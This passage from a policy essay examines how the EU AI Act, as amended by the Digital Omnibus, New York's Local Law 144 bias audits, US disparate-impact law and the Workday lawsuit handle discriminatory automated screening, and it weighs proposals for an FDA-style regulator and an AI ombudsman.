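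Article 86 gives those people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, as quoted in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that people can't challenge an unfair decision if they don't know why a company made it. That is true of mistakes in someone's file, but an honest explanation can still leave a gap between groups hidden, as it did on the score sheet of the woman with the career break. AlgoSoc has published an argument that the right may add little in practice, because EU data protection law already contains a similar one.

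### What the Digital Omnibus changed

Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Duties for systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and welfare moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Duties for AI in products that already have EU safety rules, such as medical devices, now begin on 2 August 2028.

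Systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until someone significantly changes their design. An employer that buys a CV-ranking program in 2027 could therefore keep using it for years without the Act's protections applying. Systems intended for public authorities, such as a city's program like Smart Check, must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

It is unclear whether anyone can enforce the right to an explanation before December 2027. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* notes that the postponement covers only Chapter III of the Act. The right is in Article 86, in a later chapter, so it still seems to apply from 2 August 2026, the date given in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*. But Chapter III contains the rules that classify systems as high-risk and the duty to tell people that a system helped make a decision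 about them. People who don't know that a program assessed them are unlikely to ask for an explanation.

The Omnibus also changed who may use sensitive data to look for bias. EU data protection law gives special protection to "special categories" such as ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation. Sex and age are not among them, so testing for bias against women never depended on this rule. The original Act let only providers of high-risk systems process the special categories for bias detection and correction. A new Article 4a, already in force, extends the permission to deployers and to the providers of other AI systems and models. They must meet the same conditions:

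- The processing is strictly necessary, and other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough.
- They protect the data, for example by replacing names with codes, and limit and record who has access.
- No other party receives or gets access to the data.
- They delete the data once they have corrected the bias, or earlier if the retention period ends.
- They record why they needed the data.

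This removes an obstacle to measuring gaps between ethnic groups, but two of the conditions fit badly with earlier cases. If an employer holds the ethnicity labels and a provider holds the model, the ban on sharing, read strictly, would stop them from combining the two and could also keep out an independent auditor. The deletion rule works only if a corrected bias stays corrected. In Amsterdam, bias came back in the opposite direction after the first repair, and a deployer that had already deleted its labels would have needed to collect new ones to notice.

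The permission also brings no new duty to test for bias, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) points out. Providers of high-risk systems will still have to test under Article 10, but deployers can choose not to check how their systems treat ethnic minorities. The *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, criticises the Omnibus for weakening or complicating the safeguards on sensitive data. The conditions for using such data are largely those of the original Act, but more organisations can now rely on them, and authorities will find it harder to check all of these organisations.

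EDRi also objects to changes in the oversight of fundamental rights. Equality bodies and similar organisations can obtain documents about a system, but under the amended Article 77 they request them through the market surveillance authority, the national body that enforces the Act. Where necessary, that authority must ask the provider or deployer for them. The arrangement could help a small equality body with no technical staff, but only where the authority exists. When the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* appeared in summer 2026, a year after the deadline, several member states had not appointed authorities for some kinds of AI system.

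### New York City's published audits

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, regulates much less and is more exact. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates for a job or promotion must have an independent auditor test it for bias every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio for each sex, each ethnic group and each combination of the two:

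impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

At employer X above, the ratio for women is 40% ÷ 60%, or 0.67. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. The New York law sets no minimum, however, so X could publish its 0.67 and keep using the program. X might not have to publish that figure, because under some conditions an employer can rely on an audit that pools data from several employers. The pooled ratio for X and Y is 1.0. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability.

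Few employers seem to have published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers, and they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law. Some may not have used such tools, and the law covers only tools that largely replace a person's judgement, and employers decide whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from one that is disobeying, which the researchers call "null compliance". Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8, but employers with bad results had a reason to conclude that the law did not apply to them, so the published audits are weak evidence about hiring tools in general.

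The city did little to check whether companies complied. An audit published by New York State's comptroller in December 2025 found that the responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and identified one case of non-compliance. The auditors reviewed the same companies and identified at least 17 possible cases. The department had relied mainly on complaints and received only two in two years, which is not surprising because candidates can't see which tool rejected them.

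New York set the fairness measure, required publication of the bias test results, and let employers decide whether they were covered. The EU will cover more systems and give regulators more power, but it lets providers choose the measure and doesn't require them to publish their bias tests. A law could combine New York's publication requirement with the EU's powers of inspection, and require each deployer to report its own results.

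### American policy and the Workday lawsuit

The concept of "disparate impact" in American discrimination law suits biased software well because claimants don't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. An employment practice has a disparate impact if it applies the same rule to everyone but excludes one group much more than another. It can then be illegal unless the employer shows that the job requires it.

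Federal agencies have largely stopped enforcing disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give this enforcement low priority, and that September the agency that handles job discrimination complaints told its staff to close those based only on disparate impact. Applicants can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and an executive order can't repeal a statute, but they have to find the evidence and pay the lawyers themselves.

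States could take over some of the work. Colorado passed a law in 2024 that, as first written, required both developers and deployers of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Industry strongly opposed it. In August 2025 legislators moved its start date from February to June 2026, which gave them another session to rewrite it before any company had to comply.

The most important test of who is liable has come from a private lawsuit against Workday, which sells software that many large employers use to screen applicants. The applicants in the case, which began in 2023, allege that its screening discriminated against Black people, women and people over 40. Judge Rita Lin let the case continue in 2024, on the theory that a software company can be liable as the employers' agent. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*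 (2026), a Reuters report, describes her latest ruling, from June 2026. Lin held that California's discrimination law can apply to Workday even when the applicants and jobs are outside the state, because the alleged conduct took place at its California headquarters. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds.

She also let the applicants pursue a claim that the software screens out disabled people through proxies such as gaps in their employment history. Workday calls the allegations false. It says its technology looks only at qualifications, not protected traits, that it tests its products for harm to protected groups, and that its tools "do not make hiring decisions". A program that ignores protected traits can still screen people out through proxies, though nothing has yet shown that Workday's program penalises employment gaps.

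The point about decisions is harder to judge. An employer makes the final choice, but it can't choose applicants it never sees because of a ranking. If courts accepted that a vendor never decides and that an employer only follows a neutral score, applicants would have nobody to hold responsible. Lin's rulings make that outcome less likely, though they decide only whether the case can proceed. Claims Journal notes that there has been little litigation over such tools, partly because many applicants don't know employers use them.

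### Confidential review on the model of drug approval

Wellner proposes two institutions for problems that individuals can't solve alone. One is a regulator that works like the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), an idea she takes from SHERPA, an EU-funded research project. Drug companies show the FDA how they developed a drug, and the FDA judges on patients' behalf whether it is safe and effective. The FDA keeps the companies' information secret. An AI regulator could examine algorithms and datasets in the same confidential way before a company sells them.

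Under the EU's AI Act, providers will assess their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including hiring. Among the uses that the Act lists by purpose, outside assessment currently applies only to biometric systems. Regulators can inspect a system later. The Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office demand access to systems, enter business premises and appoint independent experts, but only for certain systems, such as those on very large platforms or those whose provider also developed the general-purpose model they are built on.

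An obvious objection to prior approval is the workload for regulators. Laux and Ruschemeier cite a Commission estimate that 5% to 15% of AI systems on the EU market are high-risk, and providers update software far more often than drug companies change a drug. A regulator that had to approve each version would either delay fixes, including those for bias, or approve them without proper review. It could review only systems that affect many people, but it would then miss a program used by one small city.

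Expertise is a more serious problem, and hiring better engineers would only partly solve it. A drug works roughly the same way in any hospital, while the effect of a screening program depends on who applies and what the deployer does with the score. A regulator that had examined the reweighted Smart Check on past applications would have found almost no gap between nationalities and might well have approved it. The FDA avoids this mistake by requiring trials on patients. An AI regulator would need a similar test, such as a limited pilot with results by group, and the power to withdraw its approval afterwards.

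Capture is the danger that a regulator comes to serve the companies it supervises. Confidentiality makes capture harder to detect, because outsiders can't check the regulator's work. A regulator could keep code and personal data secret but publish which groups it compared, which measure it used and what it found. Outsiders could then look for what it had missed, as they did with Meta's advertising system. Funding can also increase the risk of capture. The FDA's fees on drug companies spare taxpayers but make the agency partly dependent on the industry. Under the Omnibus, the AI Office can recover its costs only from companies that have broken the rules, which avoids this dependence but brings in nothing from companies that comply.

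### An ombudsman whom companies must answer

Wellner also proposes an ombudsman, an independent official who investigates complaints, for people who notice a bias and get only an automatic reply. They can go to the press or to court, but the press may not be interested and courts are slow and expensive. An ombudsman could demand a coherent answer within a reasonable time. Wellner suggests either a public office or a post in every company above a certain size.

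The AI Act already contains a weaker version of Wellner's ombudsman. Under Article 85, reproduced in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, anyone with grounds to think that someone has broken the Act may complain to the market surveillance authority, which takes complaints into account in its inspections. Wellner's ombudsman would also get the person who complained a reply from the company, which the Act doesn't guarantee.

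An ombudsman would cost less than an approval agency because it would act only when someone complains. That is also the proposal's main weakness, because New York's two complaints in two years suggest that few rejected applicants would complain. Wellner mentions that some ombudsmen can start investigations themselves, and for biased decisions this power would matter more than the right to a reply. The ombudsman would also need staff who can compare outcomes between groups. The regulator lacks this expertise, and the ombudsman would too unless the two shared it.

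A company's own ombudsman would know its systems well and could get answers quickly, but would depend on the company for a salary. A public ombudsman would be more independent but have less contact with the engineers. Complaints to either could achieve nothing, since a company can answer politely and on time without changing anything. For example, Employer X could truthfully tell a rejected woman that its program had passed a test on 400 applicants. Her complaint would be more likely to lead to change if the ombudsman could make X count its own results and could pass them to a regulator with the power to stop the program.
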